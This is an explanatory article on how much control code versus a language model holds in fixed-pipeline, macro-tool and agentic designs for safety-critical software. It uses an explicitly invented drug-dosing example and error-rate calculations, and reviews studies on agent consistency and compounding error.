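# Fixed-pipeline, macro-tool and fully agentic designs for language models in safety-critical software

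## Pipelines, agents and the designs between them

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Developers now build these models into larger software, where other programs read the output and act on it. Designs differ in how much the model's output determines what the software does next. At one extreme, ordinary code sets every step in advance and uses the model only to fill in the result of a step. At the other, the model selects an action, receives the result and selects another, until it stops. Many designs lie between the two. The choice matters most in safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can contribute to injury, death or serious damage, because its makers have to show before release what the system can and cannot do.

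### How a model comes to act

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(score/T) by the sum of exp(score/T) over the whole vocabulary, where T is a setting called the temperature. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the model scores the vocabulary again.

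*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service assistant has four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, these scores give probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45%. A decoder that always takes the top token looks up the order every time, while one that samples at a temperature of 1 does something else in more than a third of runs.

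A language model produces text, so it needs tools to change anything in the world. A tool is an operation in ordinary software that the model can request by name, with arguments. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the model only writes the request. The surrounding system holds the passwords and the working code, runs the call, and can feed the result back to the model as more text.

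Developers can add a validator, which is ordinary code that accepts or rejects a model's proposal before it takes effect. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. Code checks the parameters of each call and runs a simulation before any command reaches a vehicle. A failed check stops the run and alerts a human.

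An agent is a language model running in a loop with its tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. The agent's action space is the set of things it could do, which for practical purposes includes the arguments and order of tool calls as well as the list of tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the agent's behaviour as a policy, a function that takes the history of the run so far and returns a probability for each action. Each round adds to that history, so one different token early on can change a tool call, its result, and the rest of the run.

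### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A developer can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token, but the output can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order changes the scores slightly, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, which one ranks first can change. Willison (2025), quoting the company Thinking Machines Lab, says users run into this mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server.

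Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small model's output. They ran the same sequences alone and then in batches of 32, and the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing. Each token feeds into the next step, so one change can alter the text that follows. On school mathematics problems, in a number format that rounds more coarsely, 53.8% of a model's answers differed at some point between the two conditions. High-precision arithmetic removed every change in their test but took roughly twice the memory and computing.

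Other variation comes from outside the model, such as when a database changes between runs, a web page fails to load, or a timeout triggers a retry. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not prevent any of these. Fixing the order of the steps therefore does not guarantee the same results. A program can run the same steps every time and still extract a different number from the same document.

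### Safety-critical software and two uses of models

Safety engineers start by identifying hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as an excessive dose ready to be given. They then work back from each hazard to requirements that the system must meet. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents and proposes enforcing the requirements on tool calls as they leave the model. The paper accepts that this makes the agent less capable, arguing that filters and model-based judges catch some problems but offer no guarantees.

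Machine learning fits awkwardly into this tradition because it is hard to explain why a function built on it behaves as it does, and hard to guarantee the function's performance, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The report covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps people design and develop safety functions.

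The last of these differs in kind from the others. A model inside a running system acts on live cases, so if it misreads a patient's weight, the wrong dose may reach the patient the same day. When a model helps engineers write the software or list its hazards, people can review and test its output before anyone depends on it, but an error that survives the review goes into every copy of the product. Evidence that a design works for one use therefore applies only partly to the other.

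### Workflows and agents

In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang draw a distinction between workflows and agents that much of the field now uses. They define workflows as systems whose models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They recommend the simplest solution that works. Workflows give predictability on well-defined tasks, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound.

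The line between workflows and agents is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Anthropic classifies the "orchestrator-workers" pattern, in which one model divides a task into subtasks that no developer listed and hands them to other models, as a workflow. Weber reports that some authors consider the same pattern autonomous because a model determines how many calls the system makes. People also disagree about the word "agent". Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while Reid and colleagues apply it only to systems with a loop. The narrower sense is more useful for safety. In that sense, an agent is a system in which the model repeatedly chooses the next action, receives the result and decides when to stop.

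Dividing designs into pipelines and agents also hides how much authority the model has. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of designs on the automation platform n8n, sorts them by where the model's output goes. The output may trigger an outside action directly, pass through a coded condition first, or serve only as a draft. A workflow that saves an email for a person to send can have nearly the same steps as one that sends the email itself.

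### Five designs

A finer scale orders designs by which decisions are fixed in code before the run begins. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) uses a similar scale, running from agents that devise their own procedure to plain code with no model. Its intermediate levels differ in how much of the procedure the designers spell out to the model. Written guidance is weaker than code, however, because a model can depart from its instructions but cannot change a decision that the program makes without calling it.

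| Design | What code settles in advance | What the model decides during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Code without a model | Everything | Nothing |
| Fixed pipeline with model steps | The steps and their order | The content of some steps |
| Pipeline with limited model choices | The steps, the points of choice and the permitted options | Content, and which permitted option to take |
| Model with a few macro-tools | The sequence inside each tool | Which tool to call, with what arguments, in what order, and when to stop |
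| Agent with primitive tools | What each small operation does | The whole sequence, and when to stop |

A pipeline with branches still counts as fixed if code evaluates the branch conditions. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, a customs system for Chinese tariff codes that takes a product description through six stages. Early on, the model extracts attributes such as material and function, and a search retrieves about forty candidate headings. The model then cuts these to about ten, and to three once the program has loaded the relevant legal notes. Later stages determine the subheading and the final score. Every stage has strict input and output formats. The model may demote a candidate because a legal note excludes it, but it cannot skip a stage or rearrange the plan.

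In a hybrid design, code fixes some decisions about the course of the run and the model makes the others. A pipeline becomes a hybrid when it lets the model decide what happens next at one set point. The common form is routing, in which the model assigns a customer's message to one of several categories and code runs the procedure for that category. A model with macro-tools is also a hybrid, but there the model controls the overall run and each tool runs a fixed sequence of steps.

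### Macro-tools and merged tools

A primitive tool does one small operation, such as reading one record. A macro-tool runs a fixed sequence of operations in one tool call. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches an employee's passport by searching for the employee's identifier and then requesting the document, with a model call between the two steps. A combined tool does both steps without that model call.

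"Macro-tool" is not a settled term. That paper uses "meta-tool". *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) uses "composite tool" for an operation that a developer assembles from smaller calls, and notes that the model still decides when to call it and how to interpret the result. *DADL* (2026), a language for describing tool libraries, also uses "composite tool", as does *AgentSM* (2026), whose composite tools combine pairs of calls that regularly occurred in sequence in past runs. *AnyAct* (2026) uses "workflow tool". In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a "macro" is a recurring pattern of actions that the surrounding program recognises and completes, so the model never selects it.

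In *SkillCraft* (2026), a "skill" is a script of tool calls that the agent writes, saves and reuses. Like a developer's macro-tool, it reduces the number of model calls. But if the agent writes the script during a task, nobody has reviewed the sequence of calls before it runs, and that review is most of what a macro-tool contributes to a safety argument.

A merged tool offers many separate operations through a mode argument, which shortens the list of tools but not necessarily the run. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, built several interfaces to the same simulated devices and wrote a reference solution for each. In one task, the agent has to secure a house for the night. The solution takes eight calls with eight primitive tools, three with what they call "task-level" tools, and five with a single merged tool, where each call names a different action.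 Real tools can combine the task-level and merged designs. For example, one of the three task-level calls goes to a tool for managing automations, which also has an argument that selects the action.

### An invented example: preparing a drug order

In this invented example, whose numbers have no clinical standing, a hospital assistant receives a doctor's note asking for a drug for an adult who weighs 70 kg and whose kidneys filter 40 millilitres a minute. The assistant has to read the weight and kidney function, choose a protocol, compute the dose, check the limits and write the order. The standard protocol gives 5 mg per kilogram, or 350 mg. The reduced protocol, for patients whose kidneys filter less than 50 millilitres a minute, gives 2.5 mg per kilogram, or 175 mg. No single dose may exceed 400 mg. The correct order is for 175 mg, but the limit check would not catch an order for 350 mg.

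In the fixed-pipeline design, the program runs the six steps in order. It calls the model twice, to copy the weight and the kidney function from the note into two fields with units, and does everything else in code.

The macro-tool version gives the model three tools. "Get patient facts" runs the two reading steps, using the same narrow model calls. "Prepare dose" chooses the protocol, computes the dose and checks it. "Write order" fills in the form, saves it and notifies the pharmacist. The tools pass the numbers to one another through a stored case record, so the model never retypes them. A call to "write order" fails if no dose exists yet. The model supplies the patient and the drug, and decides when to call each tool and when the job is finished.

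The agent has eight primitive tools: read note, read weight, read kidney function, list protocols, read protocol, calculate, read limits and write order. The tools for weight and kidney function return the latest values in the patient's chart. The model carries every number from one call to the next.

| Step | Fixed pipeline | Three macro-tools | Agent with eight primitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
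| Read weight | Model fills a field | Inside "get patient facts" | Model reads the note, the chart or both |
| Read kidney function | Model fills a field | Inside "get patient facts" | Model reads the note, the chart or both |
| Choose protocol | Coded rule | Inside "prepare dose" | Model lists the protocols, reads one and picks |
| Compute dose | Code | Inside "prepare dose" | Model writes the sum for "calculate" |
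| Check limits | Code | Inside "prepare dose" | Model reads the limits and compares |
| Write order | Code fills in the form | "Write order" takes the dose from the record | Model types the drug and the dose |
| Order of the steps | Code | Code within a tool, model between tools | Model |

Small changes would produce the other designs. If the hospital stored the request, the weight and the kidney function as structured data, the task would need no model. If the pipeline let the model choose among the standard protocol, the reduced one and referral to a pharmacist, it would become a pipeline with a limited model choice. If the agent's eight tools were combined into one "pharmacy" tool with a mode argument, the agent would still have to make the same eight calls.

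The agent is the only one of the three versions that can leave out the limit check. It is also the only one that can notice an unforeseen conflict between sources and ask the doctor about it. For example, the note might say that the patient has lost 12 kg since the last weighing, when the only weight on file is the old one. Unless a developer planned for this case, the pipeline computes a dose from the weight on file.

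## Measuring how much of a run is fixed in advance

The fixed share of a design is the proportion of a run's decisions that are fixed in code before the run begins. It is clearly larger in the drug-order pipeline than in the agent with eight primitive tools. Quantifying it is harder because a run's decisions are of several kinds, with no common unit.

### Six kinds of decision

A run requires decisions about which steps to run, their order, their arguments, whether to retry a failed step, when to stop, and what text or values to produce. Either code or a model can make each decision. Two more invented versions of the drug-order assistant show why these kinds of decisions need to be treated separately.

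| Decision | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps run | Code | Model |
| Order of the steps | Code | Model |
| Arguments of each call | Model | Code |
| Whether to retry | Model | Code |
| When to stop | Code | Model |
| Text and values | Model | Code |

Code settles three of the six decisions in each version, so both would score "50% fixed", but they can fail in different ways. Version A always runs the limit check, though it may run it on a mistyped weight. Version B takes every number from stored records but may finish without checking the limits.

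When a model makes the decisions, some kinds also vary more between runs than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word.

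Runs with consistent tool sequences were also correct more often (90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half), but consistency of arguments did not predict correctness. Yagubyan attributes this to harmless differences, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. That explanation would not apply to a dosing tool, where changing the number changes the dose.

Some developers use evidence about a particular kind of decision to choose whether to fix it in advance. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system that writes equations for how materials deform. A "Creator" model proposes the equations and an "Inspector" model checks them. Fixed code alternates between the two and supplies the numerical tests, but the Creator has wide freedom over what the equations contain. The developers found that without checks, even Claude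 Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid equations in roughly one of ten proposals, and they concluded that it was not safe to let the Creator decide whether it needed an inspection.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which an ordinary program controls execution and calls the model only for judgement. The program is complete before the run starts, but nobody can list the steps the run will take, because a judgement can trigger another function that makes model calls of its own.

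People also make some of the decisions in a run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each to the person or the model. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The classifier had no category for the surrounding program, so the percentages leave out anything the program decided.

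### Counting possible sequences

A simple measure of freedom is the number of different tool sequences a system could run. With n tools and at most k calls in any order, the number is n + n² + … + nᵏ. The drug-order agent, with eight tools and up to eight calls, has 19,173,960 possible sequences. The version with three macro-tools and up to three calls has 39, and the fixed pipeline has one. Rules that block a call, such as the one that prevents "write order" until a dose exists, reduce the number of sequences that can take full effect.

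This count has an advantage for safety work because a developer can calculate it from the code before running the system, and it covers sequences that never occur in testing.

However, the number of possible sequences depends on which calls are treated as different. If the agent's eight tools become eight modes of a single tool, counting by tool name gives only eight sequences, one for each length from one call to eight, even though the agent has the same options as before. The count therefore has to treat each mode as a separate operation. Arguments are harder to count. A call that accepts any whole number of milligrams from 1 to 400 has 400 versions, and including them all soon makes the total too large to be very informative.

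Whether to compare the arguments of tool calls as well as the tool names depends on the tools. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the consistency of an agent's actions to predict whether it would succeed. In a simulated household, "go to" made up 41–60% of the steps, and the agent's choice was where to go. Comparing arguments as well as names improved the predictions in that environment. In another, where the agents used around 200 distinct operations, comparing names alone gave slightly better predictions.

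The count also gives every sequence equal weight. Yagubyan's agents had ten tools and up to ten rounds, which allows more than eleven billion sequences even with one call per round. In ten runs of a task, they used between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences on average, depending on the model. Ten runs can easily miss rare behaviour, though, since a sequence that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of them.

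### Counting the model's decisions

Another approach is to count how often the model's output determines what happens next. In an error-free run, this never occurs in the drug-order pipeline, although the model still fills in two values. It occurs four times in the macro-tool version (three tool calls and the decision to stop) and nine times in the agent.

The number of choices the model makes, unlike the number of possible sequences, changes from run to run because every retry adds to it. It also gives equal weight to a choice with one sensible option and a choice with many.

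Ma and colleagues tell these apart by running a task ten times, finding points where different runs are in the same state, and comparing what each run does next. They match runs by state rather than by step number because two runs may face different situations by, say, their fifth action. The score for a state is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action. If each action a has probability p(a) in that state, the expected score is the sum of p(a)². A forced choice scores 1, and a choice among n equally likely actions scores 1/n on average.

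In one household task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs chose the same action and the state scored 0.44. Two later states scored 0.60 and 0.80. All ten runs then reached a second countertop and acted identically from there. The ten runs contained 60 actions, but the variation came from these three states.

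High agreement does not guarantee success. In a simulated online shop, agreement scores were only weakly related to success (rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, against 0.57 to 0.83 in the two other environments), and some tasks that failed every time had high agreement. Ma and colleagues suggest that the shop imposes the same pattern on everyone (search, click, select options, buy), which an agent can follow and still buy the wrong thing.

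Nor does either number reflect the stakes. Reading a note a second time and skipping the limit check are one decision each.

### How far observations explain the plan

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose a ratio that they intend as a measure of how agentic a system is. Let P be the plan, meaning the sequence of calls that a run actually made, and O the observations that the run produced. Their ratio is

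α = I(P;O) / H(P)

H(P), the entropy of the plan, measures how uncertain an outsider is about which plan a run will follow. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible plans, and is measured in bits. One certain plan gives 0 bits, two equally likely plans give 1, and four give 2. The mutual information, I(P;O), is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the outsider learns the observations. It equals H(P) − H(P|O), where H(P|O) is the uncertainty that remains. So α is the fraction of the plan's uncertainty that the observations remove. Noumi and colleagues set α to 0 when H(P) is 0.

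One example is the choice between the standard and the reduced drug protocol, where O is the kidney reading and P is the protocol that the run follows. We assume that half of all patients have kidney function below the threshold of 50.

| How the system chooses | H(P) | I(P;O) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the standard protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coded rule: reduced if the reading is below 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
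| Coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that follows the rule 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Model that always does the opposite of the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the model that is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are explained.

The coded rule gets the highest possible score although no model decides anything. Such rules are common. *Blueprint First, Model Second* gives the example of a workflow that branches when a reading called "old_gen_usage" exceeds 0.9, and recommends writing the condition in code so that it has only one interpretation. A model making the same choice scores higher the more closely it matches the rule. The coin toss scores 0, the same as a constant plan, although its outcome is unpredictable.

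The last row is the most worrying for safety. A model that gives the full dose to every patient with poor kidneys, and half the dose to everyone else, also scores 1. Mutual information depends only on how reliably the plan varies with the observation, so a correct rule and its reverse get the same score. It also has no term for harm, so choosing a font by the length of a document would score the same as choosing a dose by kidney function.

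Noumi and colleagues define O as everything the run observed, including the results of its calls. Suppose code tosses a coin to decide whether to read the weight or the kidney function. The result is in either kilograms or millilitres a minute, so the units show which tool ran, and α rises to 1. The coin toss would score 0 only if O were limited to what the system had seen before each choice.

It is similarly unclear whether P includes the arguments to each call. Noumi and colleagues define a call as a tool together with its arguments and target, but they also give a pipeline that always runs the same tools as an example of a constant plan. If arguments count, a fixed pipeline that passes each patient's weight to a calculator has a different plan for almost every patient, and its α is close to 1.

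They add that every increase in α is an increase in non-reproducibility. That is true only in the sense that a plan that depends on observations will change when the observations do. For the same observations, the remaining uncertainty is (1 − α) × H(P), so at a given entropy a higher α means a more repeatable plan. The coded rule, for example, always responds to the same reading in the same way.

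Estimating α from logs is difficult because long runs rarely repeat exactly. Noumi and colleagues suggest comparing the entropy of plans over repeated runs on one target with the entropy over varied targets. If ten runs on one target produce ten different plans, and ten runs on varied targets do too, both entropies are log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and the estimate of α is 0. If each plan in the varied runs is instead paired with its own observations, every set of observations occurs once, with one plan, and the estimate is 1. Many more runs, or a coarser description of the plan, would be needed to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

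The remaining uncertainty, H(P|O), is arguably more useful than α because it distinguishes the coded rule (0 bits) from the coin toss (1 bit). But it can't distinguish an if-statement from a model that always makes the same choice from the same reading, because both produce the same log. Telling them apart requires reading the code.

### Where deployed systems sit

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, classified 13 open-source programming agents by who decides what happens next. In Aider, the user decides. The model has no tools to call and only writes edits, but the program then tests them and can send errors back for repair. Code sets the sequence in two others, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Agentless is a ten-stage pipeline with no feedback between stages, while AutoCodeRover lets the model search freely within a stage. The model chooses the next step in nine agents. In Prometheus,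 the model has control inside each stage, and code handles the transitions between stages.

The agents had between 0 and 37 tools, and the number of tools was not closely related to whether the model or the code controlled the run. One of the nine model-driven agents, mini-swe-agent, is a deliberately minimal baseline, while the agent with 37 tools runs its model inside a coded search procedure. Rombaut selected the agents for variety, so the proportions do not show what is typical in use.

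Businesses appear to fix more of a run in advance. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the order of tasks in advance. One insurance-approval system always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but the agent decides how to complete each task. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

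In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 47% ran four or fewer. These figures come from 60 responses and show how soon a person can step in, rather than how much of the run is fixed in advance. A 20-stage pipeline with no model choices exceeds ten steps, while an agent that makes three free choices and then asks for approval stays well below ten. The interviews are better evidence about who sets the sequence.

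Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, so the sample is clearly skewed. They caution against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* analysed 6,003 public templates from n8n, and only 23% were straight chains of steps. In 41.8% of the templates, the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email, through at least one coded control or checking step. In 26.5% it could reach one directly, and in 22.7% the study found no route to an outside action. A person had to approve the action in 2.8%. The remaining 6.2% had no model step that the analysis could trace. Of 8,849 model configurations, 37% consisted of a chat model alone, without tools, memory or an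 output parser.

The labels tend to overstate how much control the designs include. A template counts as human-approved if even one of its routes to an action passes through a person, and a step that only tidies the format of the output can qualify as coded control. The files show how people connected the parts, but not how often each route runs or whether anyone uses the template. That may explain some of the gap between the 2.8% here and the frequent human involvement that Pan and colleagues found. Their survey also counted any required input from a user, while the n8n study counted only approval before an outside action.

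Newer data from programming suggest longer runs. In the Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The number was about 16 when the model made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the person kept control of execution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted only about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Time is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

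The same study sampled nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's developer API, nearly half of them from software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to classifications by Anthropic's own model. The company sees individual calls but little of the customers' programs around them, so a call that a pipeline dictated can look much like one that an agent chose.

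## How fixing decisions changes where errors can occur

The drug-order pipeline's code runs a limit check before every order, so the model can't cause an order to skip the check, however wrong its output is. This is the main safety argument for fixing decisions in advance. It doesn't depend on measuring how often the model would have skipped the check, and it still holds if someone replaces the model with a worse one.

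The error region of a design is the set of decisions and data fields where a mistake can still change the outcome. In the agent with eight primitive tools, it includes the order of the tool calls, the choice of protocol, the arithmetic and the dose entered in the form. In the pipeline, the model can make a mistake only in the weight or the kidney function.

Leaving out a tool prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to perform it. An agent without a "write order" tool can still write an order if it has a general tool for running database commands. A developer who wants to guarantee that the agent cannot write orders has to check every way it could do so.

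It is tempting to conclude that the error rate falls in proportion to the action space. That does not follow.

### Blocked actions and the choices that remain

When code blocks an action, the model picks something else, which may be worse. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service assistant, the model has a 1.9% chance of denying a request, the most harmful action, and a 14% chance of asking a question. If a developer blocks the question and the decoder rescales the other probabilities, the chance of a denial rises to 2.2%.

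The general condition is simple if the remaining probabilities rise evenly. Suppose the model picks a wrong action with probability q. A developer blocks some actions that the model would have picked with probability r, and a share w of those picks would have been wrong. The new error probability is

(q − rw) / (1 − r)

This is lower than q only if w is greater than q, meaning that the blocked actions would have been wrong more often than the model's actions in general. If q is 10%, r is 20% and w is 30%, the error probability falls to 5%. With the same q and r, it rises to 12.5% if the blocked actions would all have been right (w = 0).

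### The drug order in numbers

The error rate follows the size of the action space only loosely, as a shortened version of the drug order shows. The agent starts with the note and the list of protocols in its prompt, so it needs six calls: read weight, read kidney function, read protocol, calculate, read limits and write order. It chooses from eight tools each time, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences. In the macro-tool version, "prepare dose" now fetches the patient's facts itself, so the model needs only two calls. It still has three tools, which gives 3² = 9 possible sequences, while the pipeline has one.

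This example uses invented error rates in which the model picks a wrong call 2% of the time and misreads the weight 1% of the time. If these errors are independent and any one of them makes the order wrong, the chance of a correct order with n choices is 0.98ⁿ × 0.99. The agent makes six choices and fails in 12.3% of orders, the macro-tool version makes two and fails in 4.9%, and the pipeline makes none and fails in 1.0%.

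Moving from the agent to macro-tools removes more than 99.99% of the sequences but only 60% of the failures. Moving from macro-tools to the pipeline removes only eight more sequences but 80% of the remaining failures. In this model, the failure rate depends on the number of choices, not the number of options per choice. An agent with 80 tools would have a million times as many sequences but the same 12.3% failure rate. Real language models probably do somewhat worse with more options. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, reports that failure rates generally rise with the size and diversity of the toolset.

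The comparison also changes with the assumed rates.

| Assumptions | Agent | Macro-tools | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error per choice, 1% for the weight | 12.3% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% per choice | 27.2% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% per choice | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 5% for the weight | 15.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Model corrects half of its wrong choices | 6.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| All wrong choices fall in a tenth of cases | 8.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

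If the model rarely picks the wrong call, the three designs perform almost equally well, and most failures come from misreading the weight. Improving the reading step would then help more than fixing more of the sequence in advance.

The agent benefits most from recovery because it has the most wrong choices to correct and sees the result of every small call. If it caught 95% of its wrong choices and 95% of its weight errors, perhaps by comparing the note with the chart, it would fail in 0.6% of orders, fewer than the pipeline. But a developer could write the same comparison into the pipeline.

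Errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an agent builds later steps on an unverified assumption it made earlier. The last row of the table shows another kind of dependence, in which one case in ten is confusing and the model gets each choice wrong 20% of the time in those cases, which still averages 2% overall. The agent's failure rate drops from 12.3% to 8.3% because several of its errors now fall in the same order.

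*AgentForge* (2026) describes a pipeline of specialised agents for software engineering. The pipeline succeeded more often than independent errors would predict, and the paper interprets this as a sign that dividing up the work made the errors less correlated. But at a given error rate per step, positively correlated errors make complete runs succeed more often than independent errors would. Repairs would also raise the success rate, and the pipeline includes a debugging stage that can retry.

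### Compounding error

The factor 0.98ⁿ is the usual model of compounding error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states its two assumptions, that each step has the same accuracy, p, independent of the other steps, and that the language model never corrects itself. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, and a language model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. The success rate falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

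A safety-critical system might need all six choices to be right in 99.9% of orders, which would allow the agent only about one error in 6,000 choices. If the agent made only two choices per order, it could make about one error in 2,000 and still meet that target.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how models behave on a long task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time.

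Part of the decline came from the length of the history, although very large models mostly avoided this over 100 turns. The rest came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers replaced earlier answers with wrong ones, later answers became less accurate, and making the models larger did not help. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were unaffected. The study tested 2025 models and found large differences between them. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

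In the experiment, the researchers fixed the whole plan, as a pipeline does, but the models still made mistakes because they had to carry the total from turn to turn. Storing the total in code would have removed that source of error. Deleting earlier turns from the history reduced the influence of past mistakes, and a pipeline gets the same benefit if it starts each model call with a fresh prompt.

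In the drug-order example, an order counts as spoiled at the first error, so the 12.3% would stay the same even if the model became less accurate after a mistake. Recovery would be less likely, however, so an agent's ability to correct itself should be tested on runs that already contain a mistake.

### The bound from imitation learning

An early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in a task. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a skilled player of a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions affect what it sees next, so a mistake can take it into situations the expert never demonstrated. They proved an upper bound on the learner's total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

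Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each of the task's T steps adds at most 1 to the loss. The learner's expected loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most about Tε, and the learner may then go wrong at all of the up to T remaining steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track, and also caps the loss at T, since no step can add more than 1.

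For the drug order, suppose each wrong choice counts as 1 and ε is 2%. The table compares the bound with two ways errors might behave.

| Expected number of wrong choices | Six choices | Two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Each error affects only its own step | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Every choice after the first error is wrong | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 0.72 | 0.08 |

If a wrong choice doesn't affect later ones, cutting six choices to two reduces the number of wrong choices by a factor of three. If the model never recovers, so that every choice after the first wrong one is also wrong, the factor is nearly seven. The chance of at least one wrong choice is the same in both cases (11.4% with six choices), so the success rate alone can't be used to tell whether errors carry over.

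*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a tighter upper bound for tasks where recovery is possible. The extra cost is at most uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays small, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. For an unnecessary chart reading, u is small because the agent can make the right call next, but for an order that has already reached the patient, it may be very large.

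Growth with the square of T is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The paper shows that, for a given number of demonstrations, the bound on these learners' extra cost can grow only in proportion to the task's length. This result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that uses one shared rule at every step, and a set of possible rules that includes the expert's. If the expert acts randomly, the bound can again grow with the square of the length. In the paper's simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length.

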